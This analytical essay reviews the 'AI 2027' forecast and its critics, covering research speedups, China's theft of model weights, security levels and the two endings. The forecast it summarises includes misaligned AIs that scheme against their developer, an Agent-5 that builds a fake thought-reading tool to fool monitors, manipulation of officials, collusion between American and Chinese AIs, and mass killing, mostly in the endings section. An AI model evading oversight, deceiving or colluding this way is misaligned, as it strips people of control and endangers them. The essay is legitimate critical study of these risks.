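Gyges's best evidence comes from the slowdown ending, in which the President effectively shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American competitors and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. S.K. pointed out that the rivals' researchers would probably join the combined project. Gyges thought this made the outcome even better for OpenAI, which would get its competitors' staff as well as their hardware.

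In *AI 2027 response followup*, Gyges argues that people who work at OpenAI spend years hearing the facts and assumptions that make the company look valuable, and that whenever the forecast depends on an uncertain question, such as whether test scores are a good guide to usefulness, it assumes the answer OpenAI would like. Gyges does not accuse anyone of bad faith, doesn't think OpenAI paid anyone, and notes that Kokotajlo refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement.

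Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, called this explanation "completely ridiculous". He wrote that most of the main authors had never worked at an AI lab, and that Kokotajlo held broadly similar views before he joined OpenAI and had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to keep his integrity. Gyges answered that Kokotajlo's general belief in self-improving AI may be old, but that the specific path in AI 2027 matches OpenAI's strategy and is probably newer. Nanda is more convincing about motives. How Kokotajlo came to his assumptions can't show that they are wrong, so Gyges needs separate arguments for that. Lifland's account also offers a simpler reason for the resemblance, which is that OpenAI was in the lead in early 2024.

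In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus wrote that stories like AI 2027 are "practically marketing materials" for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise huge sums by persuading people that AGI is close. When outsiders who are worried about the technology tell the same story, they make it more credible and draw attention away from the flaws in the companies' version. He thinks AI 2027 therefore speeds up the race that its authors want to slow down.

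The portrait of OpenBrain is terrible publicity, though. The AI Futures Project puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when the company decides to withhold Agent-2. In May 2027 OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers. In August it assures the President that its systems are fully obedient, a month before it has a model that schemes against it. Only 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. When Harms suggested that real AI companies would be more popular, the AI Futures Project answered that OpenAI's net approval was already −24 and would probably fall as people lost jobs. Marcus himself enjoyed what he took to be a thinly veiled jab at Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

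But investors don't need to like a company to back it. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's footnotes, OpenBrain reaches a valuation of $1 trillion, and its product becomes good enough to replace most of its own researchers. An investor could find that attractive and discount the ending in which everyone dies, particularly since the scenario has another ending. As Gyges put it, nobody can describe something as dangerous in this way without also making it sound valuable. The charge would be much stronger with an example of an investor who backed a lab because of AI 2027.

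Kokotajlo has said that he worried about companies quoting the scenario to investors. He and Lifland answer the accusation of hype by saying that they have no desire to promote AI, but find it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. If they are right, any honest warning will contain some good news for shareholders, and the authors could have avoided helping the companies only by keeping quiet. But they chose to have a single winner, and could have given the same warning with three evenly matched companies, without suggesting which one to invest in.

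## How does the month-by-month structure build the escalation?

AI 2027 has 20 dated chapters if read through to the race ending. Two cover the second half of 2025, and three cover 2026, each spanning about four months. The next 12 cover 2027, one for each month, and the last three cover 2028, 2029 and 2030, one for each year.

The chapters cover less time as OpenBrain's research gets faster. In early 2026 the progress multiplier is 1.5, so a four-month chapter contains about six months of algorithmic progress. The September 2027 chapter contains more than four years' worth. Alexander suggested to Patel thinking of the team's timelines as running to 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years all happening between 2027 and 2028.

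From 2028 each chapter covers a year, even though the AIs are far more capable than before. By then the plot depends on factories and robots, which take longer to build than software. Lifland said on AXRP that the team hadn't thought much about exactly how long this stage would last, and that they put the point of no return in late 2027. The monthly chapters stop then too, so they cover roughly the period when people's decisions can still change the outcome. In the race ending, December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control.

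### Nine years of progress in seven months

The multiplier rises throughout these chapters. The AI Futures Project states six main values in the text:

| Date | Multiplier | Who does the research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Humans, with Agent-1 as an assistant |
| January 2027 | 3 | Humans, each managing a team of Agent-2 copies |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 does the coding, and humans choose the experiments |
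| June 2027 | 10 | Mostly Agent-3, though the best humans still add something |
| August 2027 | 25 | AIs dominate the work |
| September 2027 | 50 | Agent-4, which is better at it than any human |

If each multiplier holds until the next one appears in the text, March, April and May at 4 make 12 months of algorithmic progress. June and July at 10 add 20, August adds 25 and September adds 50. The total is 107 months, or almost nine years of progress in seven months, and nearly half of it comes in September. Kokotajlo told Patel that the multiplier rises continuously in the story. Filling in the missing months with a smooth curve brings the total to nearly ten years.

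Each of those years represents the progress humans would make in a year from the same starting point. Later discoveries are usually harder than earlier ones, as Lifland pointed out on AXRP, so the nine years may not advance AI as much as the nine years before 2027 did.

AI as a whole also improves more slowly than its algorithms, because compute keeps growing at its normal rate. Averaging each month's multiplier with 1 for compute reduces the 107 months to 57, or almost five years of overall progress. Kokotajlo told Patel he guessed that superhuman coders in 2017 would have made algorithms improve about 5 times as fast and AI as a whole about 2.5 times as fast. (He halved the 5, which leaves out the smaller contribution from compute.) At that rate, the eight years of progress up to 2025 would have taken a little over three.

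In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast as a person, yet this makes its algorithms improve only 4 times as fast. Kokotajlo told Patel that research depends on the number of researchers, their thinking speed, their research taste, and how much compute they have for experiments. OpenBrain soon has more researchers and faster thinking than it can use, so by mid-2027 only taste and compute still matter much. Since compute grows slowly, the speedup's rise from 4 to 50 depends mostly on AIs getting better at choosing experiments and learning from them.

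In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project team became less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The scenario's early research multipliers of 1.5 and 3 add little progress directly, but slower research in 2026 would delay the superhuman coder and everything after it.

### Each month leaves fewer ways to stop

In most of the 2027 chapters, somebody makes a decision or loses an option, and stopping becomes harder. The rising numbers wouldn't make much of a plot if people could easily stop.

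In January, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 secret, so the public can't object to it. In February the President decides against nationalising the company. In March Agent-3 stops reasoning in English, so researchers can no longer check on it by reading its thoughts. The safety team's tests in April can't distinguish a model that has become more honest from one that has become better at lying, and the company decides that the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to slow down. By August China wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement. When OpenBrain finds signs in September that Agent-4 is working against it, Agent-4 is already handling the company's cybersecurity.

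In August, officials and OpenBrain agree to an emergency shutdown system for datacenters, and even in December people could probably still switch Agent-5 off. But by then the people in charge don't want to, because Agent-5 gives them excellent advice and China is only a few months behind.

Each of these steps is believable by itself, but it is less believable that nearly all of them go the same way, with no court ordering a halt and no senator learning the secret in the spring. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer in a footnote that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. Whether they are too slow depends on how quickly events happen. An 18-month court case would be useless in a story that goes from superhuman coder to committee vote in seven months, but it could matter a great deal if the same events took three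 years.

### The tone changes when AI takes over the research

The early chapters are mostly about products and money, and they are often funny. People ask their AI assistants to order burritos, and the agents bungle tasks in ways that get laughs online. By June 2027 the story has turned to researchers who wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, most of it made by AIs. They are burning themselves out because they know their work will matter for only a few more months.

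Marcus regards the change of tone as a literary trick. He wrote, with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, that AI 2027 uses fairly neutral language early on and emotional, humanlike language later. The tone does shift in that direction. The January 2027 entry puts the verb in quotation marks when discussing whether Agent-2 would "want" to escape. The September entry says that Agent-4 "likes succeeding at tasks", after a brief apology for anthropomorphising. The November entry has no such apology, and describes "entirely new vistas" opening up before Agent-4 when it understands its own cognition.

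Some of this change in verbs reflects the forecast itself. AI 2027 predicts that later models will pursue their own goals more deliberately than earlier ones, and if that's true, a verb like "wants" fits Agent-4 better than Agent-2. But readers may pick up the prediction from the verbs without noticing that it needs support.

### How far out could the dates be?

The AI Futures Project puts its main warnings about uncertainty in two expandable boxes. In the first, at the end of 2026, it warns that the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster, because AI's contribution to research starts to change the trends it had been extending.

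The second box comes just before the committee's vote in October. In it, AI 2027 explains that the story stays specific even at this point because "the spirit of this project calls for concreteness". It adds that much of the project's value would have been lost if the story had ended by saying that the AI would find some way to win.

A factor of five in either direction makes an enormous difference:

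| Pace | Length of the events of 2027 | Length of a monthly chapter | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times faster | About 10 weeks | 6 days | March 2027 |
| As written | 12 months | 1 month | December 2027 |
| Five times slower | 5 years | 5 months | Late 2031 |

Changing the pace would also change the plot. At the slow pace, the November 2028 presidential election would fall midway through the May chapter, and a new president could take office before Agent-4 existed. At the fast pace, the whistleblower's leak, the public outcry, the new committee and its vote would have to happen in less than a week, and a rival two months behind would miss nearly the whole takeoff.

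A monthly calendar can't show that range. The heading "June 2027" looks just as definite as "Mid 2025", although the authors trust the earlier date far more. The range appears instead in a box in the September chapter, which charts how long the takeoff might last, and in the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which gives a median and an 80% interval alongside the story's date for each milestone. The forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The range has stayed wide. Lifland's more recent median for the takeoff is two years, but he said on AXRP that his 80th percentile was probably ten years or a bit more.

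The calendar shows well how little time institutions would have at the one pace the scenario depicts. In May 2027, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires everyone working on its models to get a security clearance within two months. By the deadline, the multiplier has risen from 4 to 10 and most of those people can no longer contribute usefully.

### Do the new agents "just happen"?

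Marcus argues that the scenario never explains how its AIs get so much better. He writes that Agent-2 "basically just happens, by magic", calls the account of Agent-3 "science fiction mumbo jumbo", and complains that the scenario doesn't describe the algorithmic advances behind Agent-4. He thinks the government scenes hide this gap. Where readers might expect to learn how Agent-3 works, they read that the President has seen it in a briefing.

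Marcus partly misreads the account of Agent-2. The passage he quotes, about three huge datacenters producing synthetic training data, comes from March 2027, when Agent-2 is helping to create Agent-3. In the January chapter, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on synthetic data, recordings of people paid to do long tasks, and a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the recordings cost about $4 billion a year, with 20,000 people working full-time at $100 an hour. OpenBrain also updates the weights every day, using data generated by the previous day's version. Marcus does mention this continuous learning, but objects that it would mean solving a difficult, longstanding problem by January 2027.

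AI 2027 gives two mechanisms for Agent-3, each with its own box, and one is neuralese. Without neuralese, a language model reasons by writing text and reading it back. Each token (a word or part of a word) is one choice out of about 100,000, so it carries only about 16.6 bits of information (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). Inside the model, information travels as lists of several thousand numbers. A model with neuralese would feed those lists directly back into itself, which could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a token. AI 2027 compares a model without neuralese to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing notes.

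Hao and colleagues at Meta implemented neuralese in a 2024 paper, and the box includes a figure from it. AI 2027 suggests that the leading companies weren't using the technique because it makes training use chips less efficiently. A model learning from existing text can normally practise predicting every word of a sentence at once, because the whole sentence is already there. With neuralese, each step needs the result of the step before, so the model has to work through the sentence one token at a time.

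The AI Futures Project predicts that the trade-off will look much better by April 2027, because training will rely less on the initial stage of predicting text and companies will have developed better techniques. It doesn't say what those techniques are, and it allows that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

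The other mechanism is a loop called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, OpenBrain spends far more compute than usual on each answer, by letting the model think for longer or running many copies, and keeps only the best results. In the distillation step, it trains a new model to reach the same results faster and with less compute. It then repeats both steps with the new model. *AI 2027* cites the Go program AlphaGo as an earlier success of this method.

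The loop works only if someone or something can tell which answers are best. A game of Go has a winner, and a computer can check many answers in maths and coding. Marcus accepts that synthetic data has brought considerable gains in those two subjects. But he says nobody knows how to create or check such data for many other questions, such as what might happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones. AI 2027 assumes this breakthrough in one sentence, which says that models have "become sufficiently good at verifying more subjective things".

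AI 2027 probably doesn't need this assumption for the superhuman coder, since code is relatively easy to check. Research taste is harder to train because feedback is slow and there is less data. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to build new training environments for it. In these, a thousand copies share a few hundred chips, work together on research problems, and score higher for more impressive results. Something still has to judge which results are impressive, and most of the rise in the multiplier from 4 to 50 depends on that judgement being right.

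Marcus is right about Agent-4, because AI 2027 says how large the improvement is but not what Agent-3 discovered to achieve it. In the scenario, Agent-4 needs about 4,000 times as much compute as a human brain to learn the same skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland work through the numbers in a footnote. By the age of 30, a person's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations, so Agent-4 needs about 4 × 10²⁷ to match that person's skills. OpenBrain's chips can perform 4 × 10²² operations a second, so the company could train those skills in about 28 hours if it used all of them.

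AI 2027 gives a fuller explanation of Agent-5, which Marcus leaves out. In a box in the November chapter, Agent-4 studies tiny neural networks until it can replace them with efficient algorithms that it understands, and eventually does the same to itself. AI 2027 argues that this could help because ordinary training makes only small local changes, while an AI that understood its own workings could redesign them. But to get from tiny networks to large ones, Agent-4 has to "iterate until there are techniques for understanding that scale efficiently", which describes the result but not how Agent-4 achieves it.

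Marcus's complaint about government scenes fits August better than his own example, the President's briefing in May, which comes two months after the boxes on neuralese and distillation. The project's table of milestones has AI matching the best human researchers at every part of AI research in August, but the August chapter is almost entirely about the White House, the Pentagon and Beijing. The narrative mentions the multiplier of 25 only in a sentence about how far China has fallen behind. Agent-4 is still upcoming in that chapter and is already running by the next one.

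Nobody could have fully described Agent-4's algorithms in 2025, because anyone who could would have been well on the way to building it. A fairer question is why such discoveries should come so quickly, and most of the answer is in the research papers that accompany the story. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that many readers seemed to have missed those papers, and that the papers turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate. In saying so, he concedes much of Marcus's point about the narrative.

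## Why does China steal the model, and how was that received?

By the autumn of 2027, the best argument in the story for continuing to use Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind. DeepCent is that close because China stole Agent-2 in February. Kokotajlo and Lifland invented DeepCent to avoid singling out DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba or any other Chinese company with a strong AI project.

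### Steal now or wait?

In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and the chips it makes are about three years behind Taiwan's best. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it has added the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips in a year, 30% of it smuggled. The General Secretary pools the country's AI research around DeepCent and builds a huge datacenter for it beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. But OpenBrain's researchers also have a better model to help them, so American algorithms are improving faster.

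Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Stealing Agent-1 now would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. A later model would be more useful, but OpenBrain might guard it too well to steal. The AI Futures Project ends the chapter on this choice, and Beijing decides to wait.

China benefits from waiting, because by January 2027 OpenBrain has the much stronger Agent-2. The company's researchers and fifty government officials know what it can do. Several people on the project are spies, often because China has pressured them, for instance through family members who live there. In February the President adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract, but too late to stop China from stealing the model. One of the company's monitoring AIs detects the theft, and OpenBrain tells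 the White House.

The American cyberattacks that follow do little damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to the new site and cut the site off from outside networks. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the research paper on security that accompanies the story, estimates that American sabotage slows DeepCent's research by only 3% in April, rising to 40% in December, two months after the committee votes.

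Meanwhile, DeepCent gets Agent-2 running. One of Agent-2's first jobs is to fix the software that lets China's mix of chips work together, and within about a month the chips are doing nearly as much useful work as American ones.

### What would change without the theft?

Lifland said on AXRP that China had been well behind before the theft, and that the theft is why it is only a few months behind when the committee has to decide. The story's own numbers give an idea of how much difference it makes. In August, DeepCent's progress multiplier is 10, which OpenBrain reached in June. Dean has China about six months behind until the theft. If that gap had simply continued, DeepCent in August would have been where OpenBrain was in February:

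| August 2027 | With the theft | Without it, if the six-month gap had held |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's delay | 2 months | 6 months |
| When OpenBrain was at the same level | June 2027 | February 2027 |
| DeepCent's progress multiplier | 10 | About 3 |

The gap might well have grown beyond six months, because OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's compute and would have had much better AIs doing its research.

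In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model and loses roughly all of its two-month lead, with DeepCent drawing level by December. With a six-month lead, the Oversight Committee could probably have taken the same precautions and kept OpenBrain ahead.

The theft also makes DeepCent OpenBrain's closest rival. OpenBrain's American competitors are about six months behind in July, but the President can make them stop, as he does in the slowdown ending, and he has no such power over DeepCent. Without the theft, nobody could have told the committee in October that a foreign rival would overtake OpenBrain within weeks.

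A less obvious effect of the theft is that OpenBrain, responding to human spies, hands its defences to Agent-4, an AI that is working against it. Military and intelligence staff join the company's security team after the theft, and keeping China out becomes a priority. By September Agent-4 is running cybersecurity, partly because it is a superhuman hacker and partly because the danger of Chinese infiltration is so great. This is one of the better pieces of plotting in AI 2027, and it seems believable because each decision makes sense to people who are thinking mainly about China.

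AI 2027 doesn't explore what would have happened without the theft, but the world might still have been unsafe. In August, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. China would presumably wonder the same thing, with more alarm. In the slowdown ending, it considers going to war once it fears that America's lead will become insurmountable. A bigger lead might give OpenBrain more time for safety research, but it might also give China a stronger reason to invade Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of the chips used by American AI companies.

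The October dilemma requires a foreign rival a few months behind, but China could have got that close without theft, by doing better research or collecting enough leaked secrets.

### How good is the evidence for a theft?

The security forecast builds on five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Each level corresponds to a more capable attacker than the last. Dean counts a company as having reached a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that attacker from stealing its weights within two months.

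| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | When OpenBrain's weights have this protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Already surpassed |
| 2 | Professional hackers with many possible targets | Up to $10,000 | End of 2024 to end of 2025 |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and disgruntled insiders | Up to $1 million | End of 2026 to April 2027 |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | August 2027 |
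| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | December 2027 |

In the scenario, OpenBrain is at security level 3 in February 2027, and China can mount a level 5 operation. If Beijing makes the theft a top priority, its success isn't surprising. It is harder to say whether OpenBrain would still be at level 3 by then, or whether Beijing would take the risk, which can't be judged from the security levels.

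RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer because they embody its investment in data, algorithms and compute. Algorithmic secrets are much harder to contain, according to a later RAND report. A company can keep its weights in a few places, but its secrets are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Stealing secrets also requires moving far less data than stealing weights. Dean puts the difference at around a million times, though his figures of 1 kilobyte a month for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights imply about two billion.

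In the story, China steals the model because stealing secrets hasn't been enough. It has done that for years and is still six months behind. Knowing how OpenBrain trains a model is of limited use to a country without the chips to do the same, but stolen weights let China skip the training. The theft also suits a story told by date, because it happens on one morning in February, while secrets leak a little every week.

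Dean gives no probability for a theft in 2027. The closest thing to one is a poll taken at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of the 27 respondents, 21 (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed.

The 78% is the share of respondents who thought a theft more likely than not, rather than the probability of a theft. Some of them may have put the chance only slightly above half. The respondents had also chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they may have been more worried than most experts.

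Suppose the chance of at least one theft between December 2024 and the end of 2029 was 60%, and the risk was the same every month. Over those 61 months, the monthly risk would be about 1.5% (1 − 0.4^(1/61)). There would be a one-in-three chance of a theft by the end of February 2027, but only about a 13% chance of one between January and September 2027, when a theft matters most to the plot. The risk would probably rise as the models became more valuable, so these figures may be too low for 2027. Still, the poll supports only the prediction of a theft before 2030, which is much safer than predicting one in time to affect the October vote.

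The plot also depends on the Americans noticing the theft. Ten participants in a second poll, in January 2025, gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole a frontier model in 2027. Dean adjusted this upwards because he expected the government to watch AI companies more closely if AI was progressing that fast. In the story, OpenBrain detects the theft straight away. If it hadn't, there would have been no retaliation or sudden tightening of security, and the committee might have believed its lead was much longer than it was.

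### What does the technical detail add?

An expandable box describes how China steals Agent-2, including the hardware involved and how long the theft takes. This detail has some value as evidence because it shows that the authors considered whether a spy agency could get such a large file out of a datacenter. It also gives security specialists much more to dispute than a bare statement that the theft happened.

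But the detail only concerns whether the theft is possible, which was never the weakest part of the forecast. The harder questions are political: whether Beijing would wait for Agent-2 or take Agent-1, whether it would risk a confrontation over Taiwan, and whether OpenBrain and the government would really leave security at level 3 for so long. AI 2027 answers each in a few sentences. A reader impressed by the engineering may also become more confident in the political forecasts, even though the box doesn't address them.

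The explanation of why China steals only one model is similarly unbalanced. In August 2027 Beijing's doves suggest trying again, while its hawks prefer action against Taiwan. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that OpenBrain has by then restricted its datacenters' outside connections, so another theft like the first would take more than three months. Since DeepCent is only two months behind, the stolen model would be out of date when it arrived. That is a good argument against repeating the same operation, but they admit that China could mount a more invasive one, and they rely on American intelligence to detect it in advance. Dean also expects the weights of a frontier model to shrink from 10 terabytes in April to 5 in December, which would make them easier to steal.

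### Does the story encourage a race with China?

Marcus thinks AI 2027 makes the arms race worse. He argues that it relies so much on conflict between the United States and China that it feeds the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who will then give more money and power to the companies racing fastest and spend less on making AI safe. He adds that working with China is "never even considered", and suggests a global research effort on AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

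The second complaint is wrong about the text. In August 2027, China approaches American diplomats without success. In the race ending, the General Secretary offers major concessions in November in return for a pause, partly because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with evidence of misalignment. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when he is winning, and he agrees with them. In the slowdown ending, China seeks a mutual slowdown in December, and diplomats discuss several options, including the "CERN for AI" that Marcus recommends. Marcus says in a footnote that he is discussing only the darker ending, but China asks for a treaty in that one too.

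He would have been right to say that people never make cooperation work. Both endings eventually include a treaty, but the AIs design it and use it to carry out a private bargain. In the slowdown ending, that bargain lets the American AI help overthrow China's government around 2030, after which much of the world joins a federation under obvious American control. A reader in Beijing might reasonably find neither ending much better than the other.

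The complaint that China appears as a thief and a follower is fair for the first nine months of 2027. DeepCent steals its best model and never leads the race, although it catches up in the slowdown ending. But the Americans sabotage DeepCent, plan military strikes on Chinese datacenters and repeatedly turn down negotiations. China's leader also takes misalignment more seriously than the American President does. A careful reader of the whole story might blame Washington for the disaster.

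Many people will remember the theft better than the failed diplomacy, though, because the theft has a chapter heading and China's diplomatic approaches in August get half a sentence. Marcus offers no evidence that AI 2027 has made anyone more hawkish, but the possibility matters because Vice President JD Vance says he has read it. The theft also gives both hawks and doves a reason to support better security, which would preserve an American lead. That lead would let an American company slow down, but hawks could instead use the extra time to get further ahead, as the President does in the race ending.

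The authors' general answer is that they were predicting a race and hoped it wouldn't happen. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published 15 months later, gives a fuller answer and is built around cooperation. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about it, write that its deal between the United States and China would ban runaway intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to Axios, companies in several countries would keep advancing, but slowly. *Plan A* makes clear that the team doesn't favour a race, which people who read only *AI 2027* had to take on trust.

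### How did Chinese readers respond?

Chinese coverage often left out the part about China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports on 61 mainland sources about four Western works on advanced AI. More than 20 articles dealt with AI 2027, and together with discussion on other sites they probably reached over a million readers. Only 60% of the sources on AI 2027 mentioned US-China competition, usually in passing. AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, published a timeline of the story without any of the Chinese events.

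The study attributes these omissions mostly to writers and editors, who may have wanted to avoid a sensitive subject or thought their readers cared more about technology. The state doesn't seem to have ordered them, since the English original was freely available in China and some writers discussed the rivalry openly. Most of the coverage across the four works was neutral, and the study found it serious and often sympathetic.

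AI 2027 is less likely to have inflamed a large Chinese audience because many readers saw a version without the theft. Discussion was franker on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where threads about the story drew nearly 200,000 views. Many commenters there objected to what they saw as an anti-China bias. One asked why former OpenAI employees should hate China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Others suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy, and a few responded that China should take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. Marcus feared this reaction, but a few forum comments are weak evidence of what Chinese officials think.

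AI Frontiers is more hopeful. Chinese commentators are already reading Western arguments about losing control of AI, so diplomats and researchers from the two countries may not need to start by explaining the basic dangers to each other. The study also found no coherent official Chinese line on transformative AI as of May 2026, when Beijing is about to commit fully to the race in the story.

### What had happened by late 2026?

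The predictions about security have held up well so far. *Security Forecast* predicted that leading American companies would reach level 3 in 2026, and the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about that level this year. A company at level 3 is still vulnerable to the kind of operation China carries out in the story.

The best-known real cases, however, involve trade secrets and copying rather than stolen weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the computer systems Google uses to train AI. The following month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on answers from its model, Claude. Copying a model this way produces an imperfect imitation but requires no break-in. In AI 2027 China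 can't do this with Agent-2, because OpenBrain never sells it. Real companies under pressure from close rivals have released strong models sooner, which makes such copying easier and a risky theft less necessary.

Chinese companies have also stayed close to their American competitors. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a selection of Chinese technology news, describes DeepSeek's V4 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks. In December, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public American ones. The gap could be wider, because American companies may have much stronger models in-house. But if three months is roughly right, an American company that wanted to slow down in 2026 would already face something like the October dilemma, even without a theft like the one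 in the story.

China's leading AI companies have mostly published their models' weights for anyone to download, but that may be changing. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AI 2027 expected China to become more secretive mainly after the theft, once it had a model worth protecting.

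The prediction about chip smuggling looks broadly right, though the exact scale of the smuggling is hard to check. ETO's selection includes news of direct purchases of export-controlled chips. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers with the company's chips.

Diplomacy has gone further than it does in AI 2027. In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for early warning systems and emergency responses to the risks of AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. When Xi and President Trump met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. These steps provide no way to verify a slowdown, but the two governments in the story have nothing comparable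 even in August 2027, when American AIs are already doing most of the research.

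## Why are there two endings, and what do they leave out?

The Oversight Committee that votes on Agent-4 in October 2027 is at most a few weeks old. The White House creates it after the leak by expanding a defence contract, and several officials join OpenBrain's leadership on it. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, because years of progress are happening in weeks and the whole project depends on an AI that may be working against them. Their less worried colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, which stole an earlier model, is only two months behind. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 would get extra safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continued at almost full speed.

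The website then offers the reader two buttons. One leads to a 6–4 vote to keep using Agent-4, and the other to a 6–4 vote to slow down. The same people have heard the same evidence in both cases, and only two of them would have to change sides to reverse the result. The AI Futures Project says the committee votes to slow down because of public pressure and its own fear of misalignment, but both are just as strong in the other branch. Nothing in the story causes the split, so the reader makes the decision.

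### The race ending

If the vote is to continue, OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little, which is close to what the CEO proposed. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is as misaligned as before and more careful.

Agent-4 now has its own alignment problem, which is to make Agent-5 smarter than itself but still loyal to it. It can put far more work into this than the humans could. According to the AI Futures Project, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers on the project. Agent-4 can't work out which of its conflicting drives are its real goals, so it postpones the question and gives Agent-5 the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4.

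OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, but it is far too weak to keep up with Agent-5. Agent-5 is smarter than Agent-3 and Agent-4 and cheaper to run, so it's hard to justify using them. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system. In a footnote, it builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case but wrongly shows Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless.

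From December, Agent-5 wins over the government. Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get access, and almost all of them talk to it for hours every day. It gives them excellent advice, plays down arguments for anything that would hurt its interests, and trades favours. People who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. The AI Futures Project chose not to have Agent-5 talk anyone into anything, partly because readers would have found that hard to believe. The project thinks events could go the same way even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

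Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, who both play poker, discussed this on their podcast *Risky Business*. Silver said that good players can avoid being manipulated. Konnikova replied that this is easy in poker, where you know that everyone is against you, but harder in real life, where some offers of help are genuine. The AI Futures Project answered that its overall forecast would stand even if AI were bad at manipulation. Konnikova's point fits the story, because Agent-5's help is useful for years.

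In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Agent-5 and China's DeepCent-2 have already agreed to support each other against the humans. Both countries set up special economic zones in which AI directs the building of robot factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The economy booms and governments are generous to people who lose their jobs. People mock AI safety researchers because none of the disasters they predicted has happened.

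The arms race ends in 2029 with a treaty that the AIs propose. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The new AI serves the two misaligned AIs that designed it, though it is supposed to want both nations to flourish. It values certainty over speed, so it waits, and people trust it more with each uneventful week. By early 2030 its factories have filled the economic zones and much of the ocean, and people are in the way. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies. By 2035 Earth has laboratories, datacenters and bioengineered creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", which sit in offices and approve of everything.

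The treaty depends on the new AI, Consensus-1, enforcing it. If 30% of each country's chips already run Consensus-1 when one side decides to cheat, that side would have to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. A LessWrong post on conflict between AIs, *AI 2027 response*, questions whether Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart would choose this route. It argues that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture, so it may not be practical to extract them and put them into a successor. The two AIs might prefer to fight, or to agree on a kind of Russian roulette that eliminates one of them. The AI Futures Project accepts that nobody could build such a successor today, but says it will be easy for anyone who has solved alignment for superintelligence, since an AI that can be true to a Spec can also be true to a treaty. Agent-5 has solved that problem in the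 story, so the plot is at least consistent. The slowdown ending also uses Consensus-1, so if the objection is right, both endings need a different way to reach peace.

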